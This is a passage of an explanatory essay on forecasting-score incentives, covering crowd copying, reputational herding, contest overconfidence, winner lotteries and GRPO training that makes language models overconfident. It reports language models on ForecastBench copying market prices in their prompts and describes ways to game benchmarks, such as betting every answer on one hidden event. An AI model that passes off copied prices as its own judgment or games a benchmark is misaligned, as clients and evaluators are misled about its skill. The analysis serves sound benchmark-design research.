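Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked tournament entrants by the sum of their peer scores. Because peer scores compare a forecaster with everyone else, copying the crowd earns a positive score again, so tournaments now rely more on the hidden period to limit copying.

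Forecasters can also improve a relative score by worsening the forecasts they are compared with. Sempere and Lawsen describe someone who opens fake accounts and enters bad forecasts on questions that person has answered. In the example with forecasts of 5% and 15%, one fake account at 90% raises the expected lead of a third person who says 10% from 0.0025 to 0.24. Comparing the third person with the crowd's average forecast instead still leaves a lead of 0.10. The median resists much better because it moves only to 15%, for a lead of 0.0075. The fakes also help everyone else who answered the same questions, so the trick works best on questions few others have answered, where the median is also easiest to move.

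### Staying close to the crowd to protect a reputation

People who earn nothing from a scoring formula can still have a reason to copy. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows that managers who care about what the labor market thinks of their ability may imitate one another's investments and ignore their own information. This wastes information but is rational for the individual.

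In Scharfstein and Stein's model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Able managers receive useful private information and the others receive noise, but nobody, including the managers, knows who is able. The market later sees both decisions and whether the investment paid off. They also assumed that able managers tend to receive the same information. Contradicting the first manager therefore makes both look less able, so the second manager follows.

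Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers will usually copy even without the assumption that able managers see the same things. Say everyone starts out thinking that a boom is 55% likely, and private information is right 60% of the time. The first manager has good news and invests, which raises the chance of a boom to about 65%. The second manager has bad news that is exactly as reliable, so the two cancel out and leave 55%. The second manager still invests, because a boom remains the more likely outcome and pretending to have had good news will more often look well informed. The third manager learns nothing from that decision and faces the same choice. The result depends on able managers seeing the same things only if the starting belief is exactly 50%, which would otherwise leave the second manager indifferent.

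*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that a lone forecaster has a similar incentive. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, and a forecaster's private evidence, equally reliable, points to 4%. The honest forecast is 3%. An evaluator who assumes the forecast is honest will infer that the private evidence pointed to 4%. But the forecaster expects growth of 3%, so that evidence will probably look a point too high. If the forecaster instead predicts 2.5%, the evaluator will infer that the evidence pointed to 3%, which matches the growth the forecaster expects. Forecasters who want to seem well informed therefore move toward what everyone already believes.

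An evaluator who expects forecasters to shade their numbers toward the shared expectation will stop taking those numbers at face value. In the equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen work out, the forecaster can credibly communicate only whether the private evidence was above or below the shared expectation of 2%. If both the shared expectation and the private evidence have a standard error of one point, every forecast amounts to either 2.56% or 1.44%, which removes the shading but also most of the detail.

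Both results assume that forecasters don't know their own ability, that there is a shared expectation to move toward, and that the evaluator judges ability after the fact from everything available. Any of these assumptions may fail. Forecasters who know they are good have a reason to exaggerate, because better-informed people make forecasts that vary more. The assumption about the evaluator matters most for track records. If the evaluator commits in advance to grading the size of the error, honest forecasting is best again. A fixed proper score therefore removes the reason to stay near the consensus that advisers have when clients judge them by general impression.

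Shading and exaggeration can be detected in real forecasts, because an honest forecaster's errors cannot be predicted from the forecasts. If someone shades a 3% growth forecast to 2.5%, growth will usually end up further from 2% than forecast. If they exaggerate, it will usually end up closer. Most studies of professional forecasters, including the stock analysts who forecast company earnings, find exaggeration. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) calls the evidence on analysts mixed, and cites studies in which less experienced analysts, who have more reputation still to earn, herd more.

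*Do Analysts Herd?* (Jegadeesh and Kim, 2010) found signs of herding in stock recommendations. Prices react more strongly when an analyst's new recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves closer, as if investors expected analysts to herd and treated departures as more informative. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* tests earnings forecasts using brokerage mergers, which leave fewer analysts covering a company. If analysts want their forecasts to be close to one another, the forecasts should spread out when fewer analysts remain, and the study reports strong evidence of such an incentive. In a laboratory experiment, *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani) found that people reported their information more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, though some of their behavior did not fit it.

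Concern for reputation is a plausible reason to copy the crowd, but the data do not show that it usually outweighs the incentive to differ. Competition for first place pushes forecasters away from the crowd, and the results of the earnings studies may reflect this.

### Language models that see the market price

Language models copy when the prompt contains a good answer. On one of ForecastBench's two leaderboards, models receive the market price along with each market question. In October 2025 the best model on that leaderboard's market questions was GPT-4.5, although several newer models had joined since its release. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 led because it copied the prices in its prompts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median gap between its forecast and the price was half a percentage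 point.

The best Brier scores on market questions were improving by 0.036 a year on the leaderboard that withholds prices and tools, but by only 0.015 a year on the one that supplies prices. A model that copies prices well starts near the market's accuracy, so newer models have little room to do better.

Copying the price in the prompt was not even the best way to copy. That price was typically ten days old by the time forecasts were due, and a model with web access could have looked up the current one. ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment uses the price on the due date. Dominus compared the two prices in August 2026:

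| | Price shown in the prompt | Price on the due date |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on 3,175 resolved questions | 0.0843 | 0.0767 |
| Brier Index for submitting that price every time | 70.93 | 72.26 |
| Leaderboard entries scoring no higher than that | 204 of 273 | 239 of 273 |

Dominus also tested each of 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions, and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Before the correction, Cassi AI's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did significantly better, but luck alone could produce two such results. About 90 of the entries could plausibly have been level with the market, and if all of them were, a test that wrongly declares a winner 2.5% of the time would produce about two winners. However, other people had singled out these two entries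 before Dominus ran the tests, so luck is a less convincing explanation for them than for two names picked from the top of the list.

The analysis tested entries against the due-date price, although its headline is that nobody demonstrably beat the price they were shown. The due-date price is harder to beat by about 0.008 in Brier score, almost half of the superforecasters' lead of 0.017. An entry that trails the due-date price by 0.005 would typically beat the price in its prompt. The last row of the table suggests that about a quarter of the leaderboard beat the price in their prompts, but that count doesn't account for luck.

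ForecastBench runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. The median Brier Index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. The price helped in 29 of 30 runs. But the models would have scored 70.93 by submitting the price unchanged, so their adjustments made the forecasts worse on the whole. These models had no access to news, so the 51.5 is weak evidence of how well AI agents that can search would do without the price.

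### Resemblance is not proof of copying

Many entries on ForecastBench are close to the market price, though this doesn't prove that they copied it. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation with the price above 0.95, including 9 above 0.99. One anonymous system in the top 30 had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of the price.

But half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%. A competent forecaster working alone would often come within half a point of a price like 99%, and a set of questions with many prices at both extremes produces high correlations between forecasts and prices almost automatically. Outside teams also don't publish the prompts behind their entries, so nobody else can tell whether a system used the supplied price, looked up a newer one or reached the same number independently. Humans used the prices too. The superforecasters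 saw them on all 90 of their market questions, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

Shared training can also make forecasts similar without any copying. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, ran simulated markets in which copies of one language model traded on the answers to factual questions. Their errors had a correlation ρ of 0.70. The formula for the number of independent forecasters that N correlated ones are worth is

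N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

so ten agents were worth about 1.4. Forty agents were worth hardly more. Across different model families the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2. Begin and colleagues used mostly small models and questions about common misconceptions, so the exact figures may not apply to forecasting. Still, as more traders on real markets use language models, an AI adviser may agree with the price because it makes the same mistakes as the traders.

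A better test for copying would be to change the price in the prompt and leave everything else alone. If the true price is 40% and the prompt gives 60%, a model that copies will forecast 60%, while one that relies on other evidence will move only part of the way from 40% to 60%. Running the same model with and without the price is a cruder version of this test. In that comparison, nearly all of the baseline models' advantage over a constant 50% forecast came from the price.

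### Hiding the crowd forecast

Forecasters can still copy the median once the hidden period ends. Metaculus considered a smarter bot that enters 50% during the hidden period and switches to the median afterward. Using data from two tournaments, it estimated that hiding the median for 20% to 30% of each question's life would have put this bot in the bottom half of the ranking.

That estimate is probably too reassuring now. A bot built today could submit a language model's forecast instead of 50% while the crowd forecast is hidden, then copy the crowd once it is revealed. A spot score taken when Metaculus reveals the crowd forecast prevents this, because later copying doesn't change the score.

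A platform's readers want to see the crowd forecast, but Metaculus says that it would hide the median permanently if its only aim were to reward accuracy. Hiding forecasts can also make the crowd more accurate. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied Estimize, a website that collects forecasts of company earnings. Users who could see other people's forecasts made more accurate forecasts themselves, but the group's consensus became less accurate because they put less of their own information into it. When the researchers restricted what randomly chosen users could see, the consensus improved. According to the paper, Estimize responded to this result by hiding forecasts from November 2015 on.

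Hiding a crowd forecast doesn't stop an agent that can search the web from copying one. If Metaculus hides its forecast of an election, the agent can probably find a price for the same election on Polymarket. Benchmarks that withhold prices from their prompts have the same problem. Bastani and colleagues expected more capable models to look for relevant markets without being told to, which would make their two leaderboards less distinct. The institute has since told Dominus that it plans to retire the leaderboard that withholds prices.

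Some evidence suggests that AI forecasters already rely on market prices they find themselves. In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI system with the market on U.S. interest rate decisions and found them about equally accurate. Good Judgment, which competes with such systems, pointed out that the AI's explanation for one decision included the words "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

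A test organizer can give agents an archive of old news instead of the live web, though the articles may quote market odds. The organizer can also use questions that no market covers, which leaves agents nothing to copy but also means there is no crowd forecast to score them against.

### Does the forecaster add anything to the crowd?

If an adviser can always look up the price, the scorekeeper can assume the adviser did and measure only what the adviser adds. The simplest way is to publish the score of someone who just copies the price next to everyone else's, as Dominus recommends for ForecastBench. On the adjusted Brier scale, a copier of the due-date price scores exactly zero by construction. On the published Brier Index, the scorekeeper has to recalculate the copier's score for each date because the index shifts as questions resolve. A copier of the due-date price scored 76.31 in April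 2026 and 72.26 in August.

The same idea appears in Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, who trained a language model to search for evidence and forecast events at several dates. One of their measures is called Information Alpha, or Info-α:

Info-α = log(probability the model gave to what happened) − log(probability the crowd gave to it)

A model that copies the crowd scores 0, and a positive score means the model beat the crowd. Every model Ye and colleagues tested scored below zero on 230 events. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored −0.364, so the probability it gave to the actual outcome was typically about 70% of the crowd's. The model they trained themselves scored −0.399. Before training it scored −0.726, the same as spreading the probability evenly over all the possible answers.

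Despite its name, Info-α measures accuracy relative to the crowd, and a forecaster can be less accurate than the crowd and still know something the crowd doesn't. Suppose the crowd says 50% on 100 questions, while an adviser says 90% on half of them and 10% on the other half. The events happen 60% of the time in the first half and 40% in the second. The adviser leans the right way more often than not, but the probabilities are far too extreme. As a result, the adviser's Brier score is 0.33, worse than the crowd's 0.25, and the adviser's Info-α is −0.29.

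A client who moved the crowd forecast a quarter of the way toward the adviser's would have said 60% and 40%, and scored 0.24. The adviser therefore improves on the crowd, while a perfect copier, with a better Info-α of 0, adds nothing. In general the blend is c + w(p − c), where c is the crowd forecast, p is the adviser's and w is the weight on the adviser's disagreement. The weight that gives the lowest Brier score is

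w = average of (p − c)(o − c) / average of (p − c)²

The numerator is positive when events happen more often than the crowd expected on questions where the adviser's forecast was higher than the crowd's, and less often where it was lower. In the example, the numerator is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 and the denominator is 0.4² = 0.16, so w is 0.25. If the numerator is zero or negative, the adviser's disagreements with the crowd contain no useful information. For an adviser who copies the crowd, p − c is always zero, so w is undefined.

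The client should set w on earlier questions and check the blend on later ones, because choosing w on the same questions that measure the improvement makes even random disagreement look slightly useful. The test also needs a lot of questions. With 100, the estimate of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.125, so a real contribution of that size is only just distinguishable from luck.

The crowd forecast must also date from the moment the adviser answered. On ForecastBench, a forecaster who copied the market price on the due date would appear to add information to the price in the prompt, because the copied price is ten days newer. Likewise, an agent that copied Polymarket would seem to improve on a small crowd elsewhere. The blend should therefore start from the best public price available when the adviser answered, or from a combination of several such prices.

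### When copying is useful

An adviser who copies the market often serves a client well if the client wants the best available number. Most of the entries Dominus tested would have done better by copying the market. Even on a forecasting platform, Sempere and Lawsen see little harm in new users starting from the crowd forecast and adjusting it slightly, because the adjustments may improve the crowd forecast and the practice may make the users better forecasters. But it would be a mistake for the client to pay for judgment and get a price that anyone can look up for free.

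On a platform, pure copying also makes the crowd forecast slower to respond to news. Suppose 20 people forecast 20%, and 20 others copy that number and never update it. If news then makes the event 80% likely and the original 20 all update to 80%, the average rises to 50% instead of 80%. Sempere and Lawsen expect this to happen in practice, because people lazy enough to copy are usually also slow to update. Giving recent forecasts more weight, as Metaculus does, reduces the delay.

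A record built by copying gives almost no information about how the adviser would do without a crowd to copy. Many of the questions people most want answered have no useful market, such as whether a particular supplier's AI system will be reliable enough to run a warehouse in three years. For such questions, the relevant score for the baseline models on ForecastBench is closer to 51.5 than to 68.1.

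## Rankings and prizes that reward overconfident forecasts

Copying the crowd can earn a forecaster a respectable place in a ranking but will rarely win it, because the winner's forecasts usually have to differ from everyone else's. When only the top places bring a prize, a title or a job, forecasters do best to maximize their chance of reaching them, even if this worsens their expected score.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-person example. A believes an event has an 80% chance, B believes it has a 90% chance, and the better score takes the prize. If both report honestly, A wins only if the event doesn't happen, which A thinks is 20% likely. If A reports 91% instead, A wins whenever the event happens, which A thinks is 80% likely. The lie worsens A's expected Brier score only slightly, from 0.160 to 0.172, but quadruples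 A's chance of winning.

B can reply with 92%, and the two can keep raising their forecasts until both say 100% and tie. Neither then gains by lowering their forecast, since the lower forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen. The client gets two identical forecasts and can't tell what either person believes.

In a contest among three people, the best forecaster may have no chance of winning. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, give the example of an event with a true chance of 50% and forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90%. Whatever happens, one of the two extreme forecasts beats the correct one. The person who forecast 50% could raise their chance of winning from zero to one half by switching to 0% or 100%.

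*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models two forecasters who report on the same event, each caring partly about a proper score and partly about beating the other. Their best strategy is typically to report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than their true beliefs. Well-calibrated forecasters therefore look overconfident, and so does a client who takes their numbers at face value. A client who adjusts for the exaggeration can still be well calibrated, but has to guess how large it was.

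Some contest winners have described doing this. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 college basketball contest on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. He modeled the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. The winner of Scott Alexander's contest on the events of 2022, whom Paleka and colleagues quote, used a similar rule, dividing the probability that a set of forecasts was accurate by the number of competitors who had made similar ones.

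### Few questions, many rivals

Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament to see how much forecasters gain by exaggerating their confidence. Forecasters gave probability distributions for five questions with numerical answers. One forecaster knew the exact distribution behind each answer, and 30 rivals estimated it with errors. The top three won prizes.

The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when it reported honestly, not far above the 9.7% expected for each of 31 equally skilled forecasters. The most useful distortion of its forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With 5,000 simulated tournaments per setting, the gain from one distortion is probably real, but the further gain from the second is only about 1.5 standard errors. The 16.2% and 17.3% figures are also somewhat inflated because each is the best result from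 many distortions tried.

After roughly ten questions, the gain from distorting a single question shrank sharply. A ten-question tournament is still vulnerable, because a forecaster can distort several. In another simulation, with 100 participants and 30 questions, a perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while some groups whose distributions were slightly misplaced did so about 15% of the time.

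They also simulated ten Yes/No questions with four kinds of forecaster. The most successful were skilled forecasters who took their forecast closest to 50% and changed it at random to 0% or 100%. Unskilled forecasters who got lucky came second, skilled forecasters who exaggerated all their forecasts slightly came third, and honest skilled forecasters came last.

Forecasters who gamble for a higher rank have the most to gain on questions near 50%. Replacing 50% with 100% improves the Brier score by 0.25 half the time and worsens it by 0.75 the other half. Replacing 90% with 100% improves it by only 0.01 when the event happens, which is rarely enough to overtake anyone.

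### When one event decides many questions

Adding questions helps only if their answers are largely independent. Paleka and colleagues describe an AI system that must forecast, from September 2024, dozens of political and economic events of 2025, such as whether the U.S. government would resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest system averages over both results, but a system built to top the benchmark should pick one candidate and answer every question as if that candidate were certain to win.

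They work out a simple version. A hidden fair coin decides whether every question has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of Yes, and three forecasters each give the same answer throughout. The table shows their expected log scores per question, where higher is better:

| Forecast on every question | Hidden coin favors Yes | Hidden coin favors No | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
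| 33% | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

An honest forecast of 50% has the best average score but rarely wins. With ten questions, it finishes first about 14% of the time, when the answers happen to split evenly. With 100 questions, this falls to about 4%, because a longer test makes it clearer which gambler guessed the coin correctly.

Questions about AI progress are especially prone to this. Whether models pass each of twenty benchmarks by December may depend mostly on whether one new generation of models arrives on time. An adviser who bases all twenty forecasts on a confident guess about that will seem either very good or very bad at forecasting.

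Paleka and colleagues thought it unclear whether language models gamble in this way, because the models' answers to related questions are not very consistent. But this can happen without a developer intending it, since among many systems with different biases, one is likely to be biased toward the outcome that occurred. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that any one hidden event affects results in only one period. In the coin example, a gambler tested over three periods would have to guess all three coins correctly to beat the honest forecaster in the long run, a one-in-eight chance.

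### Drawing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a rule for choosing a winner must include a random element if it is always to make honest reporting strictly the best strategy. Ten Yes/No questions have only 1,024 possible sets of answers, so there are finitely many ways to divide those sets into wins and losses for a forecaster. The forecaster can submit infinitely many reports, so at least two different reports must win in exactly the same cases. Someone who believes one of them has no reason to prefer it to the other.

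They therefore propose a lottery called ELF, in which accuracy buys better odds. With n entrants and one question, each entrant's chance of winning is

(1 + average Brier score of the others − own Brier score) / n

The part after the 1 is a relative score. It comes from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, who centered each forecaster's payment on the average payment to the others. Because the chance of winning rises in a straight line with a proper score, the honest report gives the best chance. In the example with three forecasters and a 50% event, the odds become:

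| Forecast | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| 90% | 50.7% | 10.7% | 30.7% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 50.7% | 30.7% |

The correct forecaster is now the favorite, and switching to 100% would cut that person's chance from 38.7% to 30.3%.

The drawback is that a worse forecaster often wins. With n entrants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so a perfect forecaster among 100 entrants wins at most 2% of the time. Averaging the odds over many questions leaves this cap in place. A second version, I-ELF, removes it by holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But I-ELF is guaranteed to reward honesty only if forecasters believe the questions are unrelated. Both versions also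 need a score with a worst possible value, which rules out the log score.

Frongillo and colleagues found that I-ELF needs very many questions, and proposed a method from online learning, the branch of machine learning that decides how far to trust several experts as results come in. It draws the winner with odds proportional to

e^(−η × total Brier score)

where η is a small number that the organizer chooses. If η is small, one question barely changes anyone's odds, so the chance of winning is almost a straight line in the score and honesty is almost optimal. Any report further than 4η from the forecaster's belief is certain to be a mistake, whatever the others do.

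The guarantees are expensive. These are the numbers of independent questions that their formulas require for a 95% chance that the winner's expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best entrant's:

| | 100 entrants | 10,000 entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins, and everyone is honest | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| Online-learning lottery | 166,000 | 258,000 |
| One lottery per question (I-ELF) | 444,000 | 68 million |

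These are upper limits, so fewer questions may be enough in practice. But 0.1 is a very loose standard, several times the gap between leading forecasters on ForecastBench.

Suppose two forecasters compete in a contest of realistic size, with 200 questions, and one is better by 0.05 per question, for a total lead of 10. At the η used for the table, 0.0025, forecasters should report within one percentage point of their true beliefs, but the better one wins only 50.6% of the time. Raising η to 0.1 increases this to 73%, but the guarantee then allows reports to be 40 points off. Sempere and Lawsen describe the same trade-off in general terms, saying that forecasters have no reason to work hard if the odds are too flat and go back to gambling if they are too steep.

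A contest needs even more questions when their outcomes are related. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) shows that the online-learning lottery still works if each question is strongly tied to at most b others, but its guarantee then requires about b² times as many questions. If one hidden event drives every outcome, as in the coin example, no number of questions is enough.

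Even with a lottery, forecasters will gamble for the best score if everyone can see who had it and the fame is worth more to them than the prize. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous, perhaps with larger prizes to make up for the lost publicity. Anonymity would be a poor fit for an adviser who entered to have a record to show clients.

### Does the problem go away with enough independent questions?

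Few forecasting contests use lotteries, and most organizers simply pick the forecaster with the highest total score. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) shows that this does not ensure honest forecasts even with many questions, contrary to what many assume. A forecaster who is far ahead has an incentive to report more cautious forecasts than they believe.

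In one example, a forecaster knows the true chance of every event, which is always 10% or 90%, and the others know nothing and say 50%. The informed forecaster can lose only through an unlucky run of surprises, and moving every forecast halfway toward 50% protects against that. With 32 questions that each have a 10% chance of Yes, honest forecasts of 10% win if at most nine events happen, while forecasts of 30% win if at most 12 do. Hedging gives a worse expected score but wins in more cases, however many questions there are.

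By my calculation, though, hedging raises the leader's chance of winning only from 99.92% to about 99.9995%, and I doubt that many people would distort 32 forecasts for that. A client who wants to find the best forecaster still finds the right person, but one who wants the forecasts themselves receives 30% where the expert believed 10%.

Monroe and colleagues also prove that two competing forecasters will both report close to what they believe if each thinks they have a fair chance of winning and is unsure how the other will do. In a close contest, each small improvement in score adds about the same amount to the chance of winning, so maximizing the score nearly maximizes the chance of winning. The proof requires each forecaster's chance of winning to be roughly between 20% and 80%.

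Most contests have more than two good forecasters. Each must beat the best of the others, who will probably have been lucky as well as good, so each again has a reason to exaggerate. Monroe and colleagues expect this exaggeration and point to contest winners who admit to it. They think the best forecaster still usually wins when there are many questions, but they have not proved it. They recommend showing less on the leaderboard during a contest, because people who know they are far ahead or far behind have the most reason to distort their forecasts.

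### Metaculus's squared scores

Metaculus divides prize money without a lottery, in proportion to the square of each entrant's total peer score, which also decides the ranking. Entrants with a negative total get nothing. Metaculus calls this method "essentially proper" if a tournament has enough independent questions.

How many is enough depends on the forecaster. Squaring makes a gain worth more than an equal loss, so it rewards risk. A forecaster who wants the largest expected prize should multiply the honest odds on a question by

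(total score if the answer is Yes) / (total score if the answer is No)

Suppose the others all say 50% on a question and the forecaster believes 70%. The best report then depends on the forecaster's total from the other questions:

| Total peer score from other questions | Best report for a belief of 70% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 200 | 99.9% |
| 500 | 74% |
| 1,000 | 72% |
| 5,000 | 70.4% |

A forecaster who averages +20 on 50 questions has a total of 1,000 and almost no reason to exaggerate. Someone with a total of 200 does best by betting as heavily as the site allows, because a disastrous result would lose them only the small prize that 200 would have earned. The rule therefore works well for a client who looks only at the leaders, provided that no weak entrant has joined them through a lucky gamble.

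Since June 2025, Metaculus has also paid no prizes below $50, which gives forecasters a reason to gamble to reach that small threshold. It changes the weights of related questions, typically when they belong to a group and are highly correlated. This works for twelve questions that are clearly about one election, but the organizer has to spot the connection in advance, and questions that look unrelated may depend on the same hidden factor, such as the pace of AI progress.

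## Training a language model on forecast scores

To train a language model on forecast scores, the trainer asks it the same question several times, scores each forecast against the outcome, and adjusts the model to give forecasts like the better ones more often. This need not encourage exaggeration as contests do, because the training can reward a forecast for how far it beats the others, not just for coming first. But the most common algorithm includes a step that removes this protection. The trainer's choices about refusals and data can also teach the model habits that have little to do with forecasting skill.

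### From a settled question to a changed model

Training a language model on forecast scores is a kind of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Waiting for events to happen could take months, so trainers mostly use questions that have already resolved and hide the outcomes from the model.

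Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) describe a typical setup in *Future-as-Label*. They chose a cutoff date for each question, generated a Yes/No question from news published before it, and gave the forecasting model only text from before the cutoff. A second language model, which never saw the forecasts, read later news and decided how the question had resolved. All the events took place after the forecasting model's training data ended, so it could not have memorized the answers. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a live version, in which the model trains day by day on real outcomes.

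Most of this work uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm first developed for mathematics problems. The model answers each question several times, usually between four and 16, and its answers differ because it chooses its words partly at random. The algorithm scores each forecast and subtracts the group's average score to get the forecast's advantage. It then makes every word of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the model searches for news, the algorithm adjusts the likelihood of its search queries but not of the articles it finds.

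Suppose the reward is minus the Brier score and the model gives four forecasts for one question:

| Forecast | Reward if Yes | Advantage if Yes | Reward if No | Advantage if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.64 | −0.305 | −0.04 | +0.195 |
| 40% | −0.36 | −0.025 | −0.16 | +0.075 |
| 50% | −0.25 | +0.085 | −0.25 | −0.015 |
| 70% | −0.09 | +0.245 | −0.49 | −0.255 |

On any single question, training favors the forecast closest to the actual outcome, even if that forecast was reckless. These effects balance out only over many questions. If events like this one happen 30% of the time, the 20% and 40% forecasts each have an average advantage of +0.045, the 50% forecast has +0.015, and the 70% forecast has −0.105. The model therefore learns to move toward 30%.

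In general, if q is the true chance, the expected advantage of a forecast p is

(average squared distance of the group's forecasts from q) − (p − q)²

The question's difficulty, q(1 − q), cancels out, as it does in other relative scores, so a model gains nothing from being given an easy question. It also can't choose easy ones, because the trainer assigns the questions. If all the forecasts in a group are the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even if the forecast was badly wrong.

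### How dividing by the spread undoes a proper score

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which keeps changes to the model similar in size from question to question. This does little harm when an answer is simply right or wrong, but it makes a proper score improper when the answer is a probability.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and half the model's forecasts are 60% and half are 80%. Both are ten percentage points off, so a proper score should favor neither.

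| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for forecasting 60% | −0.16 | −0.36 |
| Reward for forecasting 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 |
| Lead of the 80% forecast | +0.12 | −0.28 |
| Standard deviation of the rewards | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Lead after dividing | +2 | −2 |

Before the division, the expected lead of the 80% forecast is 0.7 × 0.12 − 0.3 × 0.28 = 0. After it, the expected lead is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = +0.8. The 80% forecast loses more when wrong than it gains when right, but the division removes this difference, so the better-scoring forecast gets the same reward however large its lead. This creates the same incentive as a two-person contest for a single prize, and it is the same flaw that makes standardized scores improper for ranking people.

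Ye and colleagues, who trained the forecasting system AlphaBet, work out which probability the model learns to report. Let q(k) be the honest probability of outcome k, and σ(k) the standard deviation of the rewards that the model's forecasts would receive if k happened. The training then favors

**q(k) / (σ(k) + ε), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all outcomes**

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the example, 0.7/0.06 is 11.67 and 0.3/0.14 is 2.14, so the training favors a forecast of 11.67/13.81, or 84%, for an event with a 70% chance.

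The distortion then feeds on itself. If the model's forecasts cluster closely around some value m, the formula simplifies: the favored odds are the honest odds multiplied by the odds of m. For an event with a 70% chance, this gives:

| Model's forecasts cluster around | Forecast that the training favors |
|---|---|
| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 90% | 95% |

The favored forecast is always higher than the current one, so the model keeps moving toward 100%. For events less likely than 50%, the model moves toward 0%. The log score gives the same table, so choosing a different proper score does not help.

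The formula describes one step of training with very large groups, but real groups have perhaps four to 16 forecasts. Ye and colleagues also point out that with three or more outcomes, the division can flatten a forecast or move probability between outcomes instead of exaggerating the forecast. They prove that subtracting the group average preserves the incentive to report honestly, so the remedy is to subtract the average and skip the division.

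### What happens in practice

Bereket and Leskovec had already found this overconfidence for Yes/No outcomes in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025). Their first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each category with its own true chance of Yes, and a minimal model that could only pick a probability from 1% to 99%. With the division, the model eventually gave 99% for every category with a chance above 50% and 1% for every category below it. Its calibration error, the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened, was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it.

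The second experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether reducing a particular gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. The two versions' predictions were on the right side of 50% almost equally often, 67% and 68% of the time, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues saw the same effect on real events in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). They trained a model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket. With the division, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, 7.9% were that extreme. But some answers then switched between English and Chinese or broke down into fragments, so the researchers had to add penalties for gibberish.

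AlphaBet is a newer and stronger test. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a language model released in July 2025, to search a dated news archive, read articles, run calculations and then forecast. The training set had 1,028 Polymarket events, most with more than two possible outcomes, and the model forecast each event on several dates. On 230 later events from the Forecast-Dojo benchmark, its Brier score improved from 0.366 to 0.313 on the scale used here (0.731 to 0.626 on a 0-to-2 scale). Spreading the probability evenly over the possible outcomes scored 0.386. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model to begin with, scored 0.312 with the same tools.

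The gain could come from finding better evidence or from turning evidence into better probabilities. To separate the two, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and gave them to several models that couldn't search. Switching from the untrained model's articles to the trained model's improved scores by only 0.006 to 0.008. When both models read the same articles, the trained one was better by about 0.03, and with no articles it was still better by 0.018. So most of the improvement was in reporting probabilities, and more than half of that appeared without any evidence to interpret.

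They also trained versions with and without the division, using first the Brier score and then the log score as the reward. These are the Brier scores on the test events at the end of those training runs:

| Reward | With the division | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.382 | 0.337 |
| Log score | 0.390 | 0.344 |

Both versions trained with the division scored worse than the untrained model's 0.366, although they picked the most likely outcome about as often as the versions trained without it. The first row overstates the effect on probabilities because, under the Brier reward, the version with the division gave 121 unusable answers out of 3,188, against three for the other version, and each counted as the worst possible score. Those answers account for about half the gap. Under the log reward, unusable answers were equally rare in both versions and the gap was just as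 large, so the division did distort the probabilities.

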